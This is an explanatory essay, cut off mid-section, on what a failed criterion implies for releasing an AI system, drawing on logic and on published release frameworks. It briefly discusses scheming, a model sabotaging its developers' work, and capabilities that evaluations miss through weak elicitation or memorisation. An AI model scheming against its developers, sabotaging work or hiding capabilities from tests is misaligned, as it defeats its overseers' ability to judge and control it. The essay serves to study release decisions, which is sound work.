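# How Much One Failed Criterion Counts Against Releasing an AI System

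## Checklists, safety cases and the kinds of condition they contain

A release checklist sets out the criteria that a developer or regulator checks an AI system against before it is deployed. An entry might be a test score that has to stay under a limit, or a document that someone has to file. Under a conjunctive rule, the system can be released only if it meets every criterion, so one failure stops the release. Whether that failure also makes the release unsafe depends on the kind of condition that failed, because some failures reveal a danger while others only remove a reason for thinking that the danger was absent.

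Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, defines a checklist as a list of factors, criteria or tasks that a person considers separately in order to do a job. His strictest example is an airliner's preflight checklist, on which he says almost every item is a necessary condition for safe operation. A smaller share of the items on AI checklists are necessary conditions.

The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Aviation, rail and other industries adopted it later. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for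 a given application in a given environment.

A safety case must include an argument about outcomes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a list of best practices the developer followed is not enough, because the developer must also explain why following them leaves the risk acceptable. A developer can still build a safety case from checklist results, such as scores below every capability limit, but must then justify the limits too. In practice, safety cases and checklists can be hard to distinguish. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in approving a conclusion without scrutiny.

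Both methods aim at a safe release, meaning a deployment whose risk is below the level the decision-maker has said it will accept. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. For a one-year deployment these levels differ by a factor of ten thousand, so releasing the same system could be safe for one decision-maker and unsafe for another.

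Clymer and colleagues define safety by an estimated probability. When judging a failed criterion, it is better to treat risk as a fact about the system and its setting, which people can estimate well or badly. If risk were the estimate itself, losing a test report would make a system more dangerous even though the system and its setting had not changed.

### Necessary, sufficient and indicative conditions

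A necessary condition is one the release must meet to be safe. In *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, Swartz (1997) defines A as necessary for B if the falsity of A guarantees the falsity of B. For a public chatbot, a plausible necessary condition is that ordinary users cannot easily get it to coach them through building a weapon of mass destruction. If they can, the release is unsafe at any level of risk a responsible decision-maker would accept, whatever the system's other merits.

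A sufficient condition guarantees a safe release. Swartz's example of a sufficient condition is an uneventful scheduled flight from Calgary to Vancouver, which guarantees arrival in Vancouver. Someone who did not fly may still have arrived by train or car. For an AI system, the counterpart is what Clymer and colleagues call inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Inability is enough if catastrophe is the only harm at issue. A system's failure to meet this condition does not show that its release would be unsafe, because people may be able to restrain a capable system.

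Several conditions can also be sufficient together, though people are bad at listing them. Swartz discusses a philosophy textbook that listed five conditions as jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. His students kept finding missing conditions, such as that the listener must not be deaf and the tape must not be at its end. The textbook also listed good batteries as necessary, but the player only needs a source of power, and a mains adapter would do just as well. A release checklist can likewise omit something necessary for safety, or list something as indispensable when it has a substitute.

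An indicative condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe release, but safe releases meet it more often than unsafe ones do. Sound used cars, for example, have a complete service history more often than bad ones, but the owner of a sound car may have lost the papers. Complete documentation may be indicative of a safe release in the same way. Failing an indicative condition is at most evidence that a release is unsafe, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the condition correlates with safety. A condition with no connection to safety is irrelevant, as baseball skill is to holding a driving licence in one of Swartz's examples.

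Scriven similarly distinguishes criteria of merit, which are part of what makes a thing good, from mere indicators. Accuracy is a criterion of merit in a watch, while the name Rolex is only an indicator, and in his opinion a poor one. He adds that people find ingenious ways to fake an indicator once they learn that an evaluation relies on it.

### Parts of a sufficient set

Many release criteria fit none of these descriptions well. They matter a great deal in combination with other conditions, but something else could replace the whole combination. The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the logic of such conditions in his analysis of causes.

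Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a good sprinkler in the right spot were together enough to cause the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without the inflammable material or with the sprinkler. It was also not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie calls the short-circuit an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

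In symbols, let A, B and C be conditions that together suffice for a result P, with none to spare. Let DEF and GHI be other such sets. If these are all the sets there are, and P never happens without one of them, then P occurs exactly when

ABC or DEF or GHI.

Each letter stands for an INUS condition. In Mackie's general definition, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient on its own.

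Mackie cautioned that "necessary part" is a little too strong, because another condition K might be able to take A's place in the set. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) therefore uses "non-redundant" instead. Mackie also noted that an INUS condition may belong to every sufficient set, which would make it a necessary condition.

Arguments for AI safety have the same shape. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two ways to support the claim that a system's capabilities will do no serious harm. One is to argue that the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. The other is for a capable system and requires three claims: restrictions keep the system from using the capability, nobody will modify it so that it can, and nobody will steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run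 a copy). The restrictions are an INUS condition. They are not sufficient on their own, because a thief could remove them from a stolen copy, and they are not needed if the system is incapable of serious harm.

### A release with five criteria

Suppose that a developer plans to release a fictional general-purpose model, Marlow, to the public. Marlow answers questions and can also work as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. The developer has adopted a conjunctive rule with five criteria:

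- (1) Marlow took no serious unauthorised actions in agent tests.
- (2) Its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are below a preset line.
- (3) Its safeguards withstood attack by experts.
- (4) The developer has received an outside tester's report.
- (5) The documentation is complete.

Real developers' criteria are longer and less tidy, but most have relatives on this list.

The rule makes all five criteria necessary for approval, but this does not show that safety depends on all five. The law requires a driver to hold a licence, yet a good driver drives just as safely the day after it expires. Marlow likewise poses the same risk the day before the outside report arrives as the day after, unless the developer changes something because of it. As worded, criterion (4) would be met even by an alarming report. The documentation criterion is similar, except that some documents do affect safety,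 such as instructions that a customer follows to use the model without harm.

There can still be good reasons to require such things. Buhl and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to verify and enforce consistently than a judgement about risk, though badly specified rules can impose practices that are unnecessary for safety. Developers who give outside testers time to report and who complete their documentation also plausibly release safe systems more often than developers who do neither. That would make both criteria indicative, though the link is probably weak for documentation.

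### A condition and its test

The first three criteria are closer to safety, but they record only test results. What matters is how Marlow will behave in users' hands, what it is capable of, and what its safeguards can withstand. A test result can make Marlow look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can err in either direction. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a model that seems to lack a capability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. The paper also describes how a model may do well on a test because it has memorised similar tasks, even though it could not do the real thing.

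Nobody can also test directly whether determined people without expertise could produce and release a weapon with the model's help, so evaluators set easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Clymer and colleagues call these proxy tasks and state the intended logic: if the system cannot do the proxy task, it cannot carry out the dangerous plan either. A system that does well on the proxy task may or may not be able to carry out the plan. Some developers also add a buffer by setting the threshold where the capability seems near, before it is clearly present. Marlow could then score above the threshold and still lack the capability, and the developer would have known this was possible when setting the threshold.

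The other two tests also have gaps. If the agent tests gave Marlow permissions that the public version will not have, an action that counted as a failure in testing may be impossible after release. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together spend more effort than the evaluators did on finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), so safeguards that pass their test may still be weak.

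No test result is strictly a necessary condition of safety. An untested model may be safe, although nobody would be justified in saying so. To be useful, a classification of the first three criteria therefore has to deal with the conditions the tests are meant to check.

| Criterion | Condition behind it | Kind of condition for a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| (1) No serious unauthorised actions in agent tests | Marlow will not take such actions in use | Necessary |
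| (2) Dangerous-capability scores below the line | Marlow lacks the dangerous capability | INUS |
| (3) Safeguards withstood expert attack | Nobody can put the capability to use | INUS |
| (4) Outside tester's report received | None beyond the receipt itself | Indicative |
| (5) Documentation complete | Usually none beyond the paperwork | Indicative at most |

### Low capability or strong safeguards

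Criteria (2) and (3) deal with one hazard, which for Marlow is help with making a biological weapon. The commitments that Carnegie Endowment describes have the form "if the model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place". A developer can meet such a commitment either with a model that lacks X or by having mitigations Y in place. For this hazard, then, low capability is enough by itself. So are strong safeguards, provided that the experts attacked everything the argument depends on, including the protection of the weights and the barriers to modifying the model.

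For the release as a whole, neither is enough, because Marlow could be ignorant of biology and still wreck a customer's systems while working as an agent. If these are the only hazards, Marlow is a safe release exactly when

(no serious unauthorised actions and low capability) or (no serious unauthorised actions and strong safeguards).

Low capability fits Mackie's definition here because it is not sufficient alone, the other conditions in its set are not sufficient without it, and another set is also sufficient. The absence of unauthorised actions appears in both sets, so the table lists it as necessary.

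Suppose Marlow fails criterion (2) and passes the other four. It may still lack the capability and have failed only because of memorised answers or a cautious threshold, in which case the condition behind the criterion still holds. If the capability is real, low capability is no longer a reason to call the release safe, but the release is still safe if the safeguards are as strong as the experts found them. Assuming that the agent tests were accurate, the release is unsafe only if the capability is real and the safeguards are also weaker than they looked. The conjunctive rule blocks the release in all of these cases, including the safe ones.

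This reasoning is only as good as the list of hazards behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that safety engineers normally list the hazards and the paths to harm before arguing about each. It expresses surprise at an argument that a model without stealth or awareness of its situation could do no harm by scheming (covertly working against its developers). The argument had not shown that every path to such harm required those abilities, so the complete safety case had to add further controls and an analysis of the paths. Marlow's developer could similarly overlook cyberattacks, for example, and passing criteria (2) and (3) would then seem to prove more than it does. The developer could also overlook a way of being safe. Clymer and colleagues include trustworthiness, meaning that a system has the capability but reliably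 declines to misuse it. Leaving that out would make a failure of (2) look more serious than it is.

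## How release criteria for AI models are structured

Marlow's conjunctive rule is stricter than the rules the largest developers have published for their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and call for new protections. A model that crosses a threshold fails a criterion of the form "the model cannot do this", but the policies usually still allow the developer to release it if the protections are good enough.

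### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI judged its 2026 models under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025 and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capabilities, which could open unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a High system needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical system needs them while still in development.

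The release rule has the same structure as the one for Marlow's biology hazard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with High capability until their safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. In every category, then, the model must either be below High or have sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, adds that High capability requires security controls in all three categories, but requires safeguards against misuse only in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical finding.

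An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management takes the final decision. New data can reopen an assessment.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the practice since then. A model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before public release, and it must pass both to be released. Within each review, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient in combination, so one layer can compensate for the failure of another. The company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its standards.

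### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The threshold for the automation of research has the most complex logic.

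Anthropic treats the automation threshold as met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Call this S, for substitution. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has three parts:

- D: Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the usual pace. The comparison is with both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended pace it has seen without them.
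- A: It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, for example.
- G: If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The threshold is met exactly when

S or (D and A and G).

Doubling the pace is more demanding than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies "effective" computing power by 9 in a year, through more hardware and better algorithms. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of this progress into one, which multiplies effective computing power by 81.

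The release criterion is the opposite of the threshold, and this reverses the roles of the connecting words. A developer that wants to show it is still below the threshold has to establish

(not S) and (not D or not A or not G).

Joining a threshold's conditions with "and" makes it harder to cross, because the developer stays below it if any one of them is unmet, whereas with "or" meeting any one is enough. Anthropic used condition G as a way to stay below the threshold in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The word "plausible" sets a low bar for the cause of the doubling, and "expect" means the company can cross the threshold on a forecast alone.

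Some conditions only trigger further review. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a new analysis. Anthropic also produces Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the danger from its models. It must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the automation threshold and the public version omits significant information.

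The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

### Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

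Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Early-warning tests provide the first evidence about whether a model has reached one of these levels. The company then makes a wider assessment and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). A high score on an early-warning test is therefore a reason to investigate further before deciding on release. In April 2026 the company also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

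According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the release rule bans broad deployment until an internal governance body has approved a safety case. A model therefore needs that body's approval as well as the mitigations. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes that version as an improvement but calls its governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

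According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The chapter leaves the choice of thresholds largely to the developer. A developer that signs the code can define risk tiers, mainly by capability, or use other acceptance criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. Before going ahead, it must find both each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable. The overall judgement matters because several individually tolerable risks could add up to too much.

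Under the code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then reassess the risk. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, although the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the Act.

| Framework | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" | Only triggers review | Who judges | What a failure sets off |
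|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All risk categories; all stages up to release | Capability below High, or sufficient safeguards | New data about a model | Management, on the advisory group's recommendation | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Anthropic | Doubled pace, automation as plausible cause, further acceleration likely | Replacement of researchers, or dramatic acceleration | Release of a significantly more capable model | Chief executive and scaling officer; sometimes board and trust | Planned protections and a risk analysis; delay only in certain competitive situations |
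| Google DeepMind | Mitigations and an approved safety case | Capability below the critical level, or adequate mitigations | High score on an early-warning test | Internal governance body | No broad deployment until approval |
| EU code | Each risk and the overall risk acceptable | Risk tiers, or other acceptance criteria | Preset points that call for lighter tests | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Further measures and a new assessment before going ahead |

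If Marlow scored above the threshold on biology, none of these frameworks would forbid its release for that reason alone. The developer would have to investigate further or show that its protections were adequate.

### How a rule-out test works

Many of the tests behind these thresholds use proxy tasks as rule-out tests. A pass shows that a danger is absent, but a failure does not show that it is present. The terms can confuse, because the model passes by doing badly. For Marlow and biological weapons, such a test would work as follows:

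1. The evaluators name the dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through the making of a weapon.
2. They choose a proxy task that any model with this ability could also do, such as answering questions about failed laboratory procedures.
3. They try to get the best performance they can out of Marlow, for example by removing its safeguards and giving it tools and repeated attempts.
4. If Marlow still scores low, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.
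5. If Marlow scores high, they can no longer exclude the ability on the basis of this test.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the evaluators chose a poor task or did not try hard enough to draw the capability out. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models substantially.

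The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months so that evaluators would not have to rush. The delay broke a rule without making any model more dangerous, whereas the missing techniques weakened the evidence that the models were safe.

After a model scores high on a test for a dangerous ability, evaluators can try a harder test or study how much the model helps real people. They can also assume that the model has the ability and safeguard it accordingly. As models improve, more of them reach the top of the easier tests, which evaluators then call saturated. A high score on a saturated test is weak evidence of the dangerous ability, because capable models without it also score high.

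### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this a precaution in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safety. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore treated the result as a lack of evidence of safety and applied the safeguards that a High model would need.

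Treating the model as High as a precaution let OpenAI release it without first settling whether it had reached that level. Safeguards were in place in case it had, at the risk of restricting the model unnecessarily. But a precautionary label looks the same as a confirmed one, so a count of the models OpenAI has treated as High would overstate how many it has shown to be that capable.

GPT-6 Astra began in a similar position but one level higher. Early in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity. It compared its response to the steps it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology. By 18 August, OpenAI had changed its wording, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. Preliminary evidence is a reason,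 though a weak one, to believe that Astra has the capability, whereas OpenAI could have made its earlier statement without any such evidence.

On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI treated the result as evidence of a dangerous capability but not as proof that releasing Astra would be unsafe, and it went ahead with stronger safeguards. Its argument for release now had to depend on those safeguards.

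On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework and, without waiting for the declaration, adding stronger monitoring across its development process, Axios reported. This was reasonable, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and a developer that waits for proof that a model is Critical may already have built it without them.

### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

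Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

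Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities, so it treated the failed criterion as evidence of a real danger. The argument for each release starts from that capability and adds different protections. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

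Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Independent reviewers at MCNAIR examined the public evidence and noted that this conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. They found that the newest automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. A judgement that rests mainly on slow evaluations by people is harder to repeat for each new model, though it can still be sound.

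Specific weaknesses can also be evidence that a model falls short of CB-2, without depending on a low score. According to *Overview*, a third party's summary of an April 2026 system card, Anthropic argued that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell short because it lacked open-ended scientific reasoning and was poor at sorting good hypotheses from bad. Such weaknesses bear directly on whether a model could replace a leading specialist, and they can remain informative after easier tests have become saturated.

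Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. Two weeks later, in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two judgments are consistent, since a model can help a skilled team a great deal without replacing its scarcest expert. But outsiders who read only that the model had not crossed CB-2 could underestimate how much it could help attackers without safeguards.

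### A saturated test of manipulation

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes a test that appeared saturated. The test measured how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range for the second tier of Anthropic's harmful manipulation threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because of the apparent saturation and because the targets were simulated people.

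Anthropic thus treated the result as a lack of evidence of safety. Saturation makes only high scores less informative, whereas simulated targets make it uncertain whether any score applies to real people. "Inconclusive" is a fair description of the result, but Anthropic would still need another source of evidence to answer the question the test was meant to address.

In the same card, uncertainty did lead Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it had not found the model pursuing hidden goals.

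### The automation threshold in 2026

In February 2026, under its old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The old policy required such a report only after a model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic responded to weaker evidence of safety roughly as it would have responded to evidence of danger.

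By April the question was about the speed of progress. According to *Overview*'s summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that progress on an index of many benchmarks had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the change in trend. Most of that range is above 2. Anthropic still concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, because it attributed the speed-up to advances by human researchers, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. In the notation above, D may have been true while A was false.

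Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. That autumn, METR checked the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, which made the result look even closer to the threshold. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

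On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

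The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic based the filing on a forecast, which it treated as evidence of approaching danger, and not on a new test result. Zinner sees a good reason to allow this, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it, and safety decisions that wait for them could come too late. But outsiders cannot check the decision well, because Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

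### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic could release a model that crossed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 made this commitment much weaker. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also says the public goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

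Anthropic used to list the controls that a future model would need. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a given kind of harm will not become significantly more likely. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its new approach. The first is that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The second is that it found listing future controls in advance too rigid, since nobody can yet specify which tests or protections will be needed. It concedes that, under the new approach, developers may disagree about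 what makes a good argument.

Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this kind of argument, it will delay its own highly capable models until it matches those competitors' risk reduction. Neither commitment covers the case Anthropic wrote the new policy for, in which a careless competitor is close behind, so crossing a threshold in that case does not oblige Anthropic to wait.

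After November's determination, it is unclear how far even these commitments apply. They cover highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the automation threshold, but the filing reported that the threshold had been met based on expected progress. The commitment for a company in the lead also covers models it will "imminently" develop, so a forecast could trigger that commitment if the lead were clear. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications.

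Critics object that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of complaints about the company, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the list with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos. These examples are evidence of good intentions, but they cannot replace a promise about what the company will do when safety requires a larger sacrifice.

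*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that the effect of the changes will depend on how Anthropic carries them out and how other companies react. This defence is strongest if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure. Otherwise, the rewrite gave up a real protection in exchange for candour.

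Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause in any circumstances, and in November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety measures. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company had raised its own standard and chose to wait until it met it, whereas the old policy was supposed to ensure such a wait.

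## What a failed criterion proves in logic

When a system fails one criterion on a release checklist, it is tempting to reason as follows:

- If Marlow meets all five criteria, its release is safe.
- Marlow does not meet all five criteria.
- Therefore, its release is unsafe.

Logicians call this form of argument denying the antecedent. The antecedent is the "if" part of a conditional sentence, here that Marlow meets all five criteria. The other part, that its release is safe, is the consequent. The argument is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

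The documentation criterion provides a counterexample. If meeting all five criteria would guarantee safety, and Marlow meets the first four but the developer has not finished a documentation section on the project's history, then both premises are true. The release is still safe, because Marlow behaves well as an agent, knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, and has strong safeguards.

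The first premise excludes only one of four possible combinations, and the failed criterion excludes one more:

| Marlow meets all five | Release is safe | Possible under the first premise | Still possible after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

After the failure the release may be safe or unsafe, and the premises do not settle which.

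### What does follow from a failure

A failed necessary condition does prove that a release is unsafe:

- If the release is safe, Marlow will not take serious unauthorised actions in use.
- Marlow will take such actions.
- Therefore, the release is unsafe.

This form, called modus tollens, is valid. Safety is now in the "if" part, so if something that safety guarantees is absent, the system is not safe. But the second premise is about how Marlow behaves in use, and a failed agent test is only evidence for that premise.

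The original premise about the five criteria also supports a valid inference from an unsafe outcome back to the criteria. If Marlow turns out to be unsafe after release, then either it did not meet all five criteria or meeting them was never enough to ensure safety. An investigator could use this after an accident to decide what to look for.

Another valid argument is easy to confuse with the invalid one. The conjunctive rule forbids releasing a system that fails any criterion, and Marlow fails one, so the developer may not release it. That conclusion is about whether release is permitted, not about risk.

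### Taking away the stated reason

Philosophers agree that denying the antecedent is invalid, but disagree about whether it can still be a legitimate way to argue. Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, defend it as a reply to someone else's argument. Their example is "If capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified. Since it doesn't, it isn't." This doesn't prove that capital punishment is unjustified, because there may be another justification. But when someone has defended capital punishment as a deterrent, the reply can show that they have not yet justified it.

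Suppose Marlow's developer tells a regulator that the release is safe because Marlow meets all five criteria. The regulator agrees that meeting all five would be enough but denies that Marlow meets them all. This objection is legitimate on Godden and Walton's account, provided the regulator concludes only that the developer has not shown that the release is safe. The burden of proof, the duty to supply good enough reasons, then returns to the developer.

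The developer's response depends on whether the regulator doubted or disproved the claim that the documentation was complete. If the regulator only doubted it, the developer can produce the missing pages. If the regulator disproved it, the developer needs a different argument for safety, perhaps that the missing pages are not relevant to any hazard. To conclude that the release is unsafe, the regulator would also need the premise that no other argument for safety could succeed.

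Godden and Walton are careful not to overstate what the reply achieves. A developer's failure to establish that a release is safe does not prove that the release is safe or that it is unsafe. This difference between an unsupported claim and a false one also matters in safety cases.

This account is hard to fault within its scope, and it may be all a regulator needs if the developer must demonstrate safety. But it treats a failure on paperwork the same as a failure because experts broke Marlow's safeguards. The developer loses its stated reason in both cases, yet most people would worry much more about the second.

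### A bet that exceptions are rare

Floridi (2009), in *Logical fallacies as informational shortcuts*, takes a more generous view of denying the antecedent. He describes it as a degraded version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, because it leaves out some of the probabilities the theorem requires. It is a "quick and dirty" way to get useful information, and it comes closer to valid reasoning when the missing probabilities matter less.

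Stone (2012), in *Denying the Antecedent*, illustrates the idea with a drug test for cyclists that wrongly flags 5% of clean riders. A fan reasons that a certain rider would test positive if he were doping, that he is not doping, and that he will therefore test negative. The argument is invalid, but if the rider is clean, its conclusion has a 95% chance of being true. If the test never flagged clean riders, the conclusion would always be true. A fan who reasons this way without knowing the false-positive rate is assuming that it is low.

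Relying on a checklist likewise means betting that few of the releases that fail it are safe. A low false alarm rate, which is the probability that a safe release fails a given criterion, doesn't guarantee this. When safe releases far outnumber unsafe ones, they can make up most of the failures even if they rarely fail.

Floridi does not recommend the shortcut for every purpose. Stone reports that he considers it a disaster for anyone trying to win an argument, because an opponent can easily find counterexamples. It is also better suited to cases where mistakes do little harm. A student who thinks "if I don't study enough, I'll fail; I will study enough; so I'll pass" risks only disappointment. A wrong conclusion about an AI release could do far more harm, whether by releasing a dangerous system or by withholding a useful one.

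### The case for "probably false"

Stone goes further than either Floridi or Godden and Walton. He offers three arguments that denying the antecedent can give a reason to believe the conclusion under attack is probably false.

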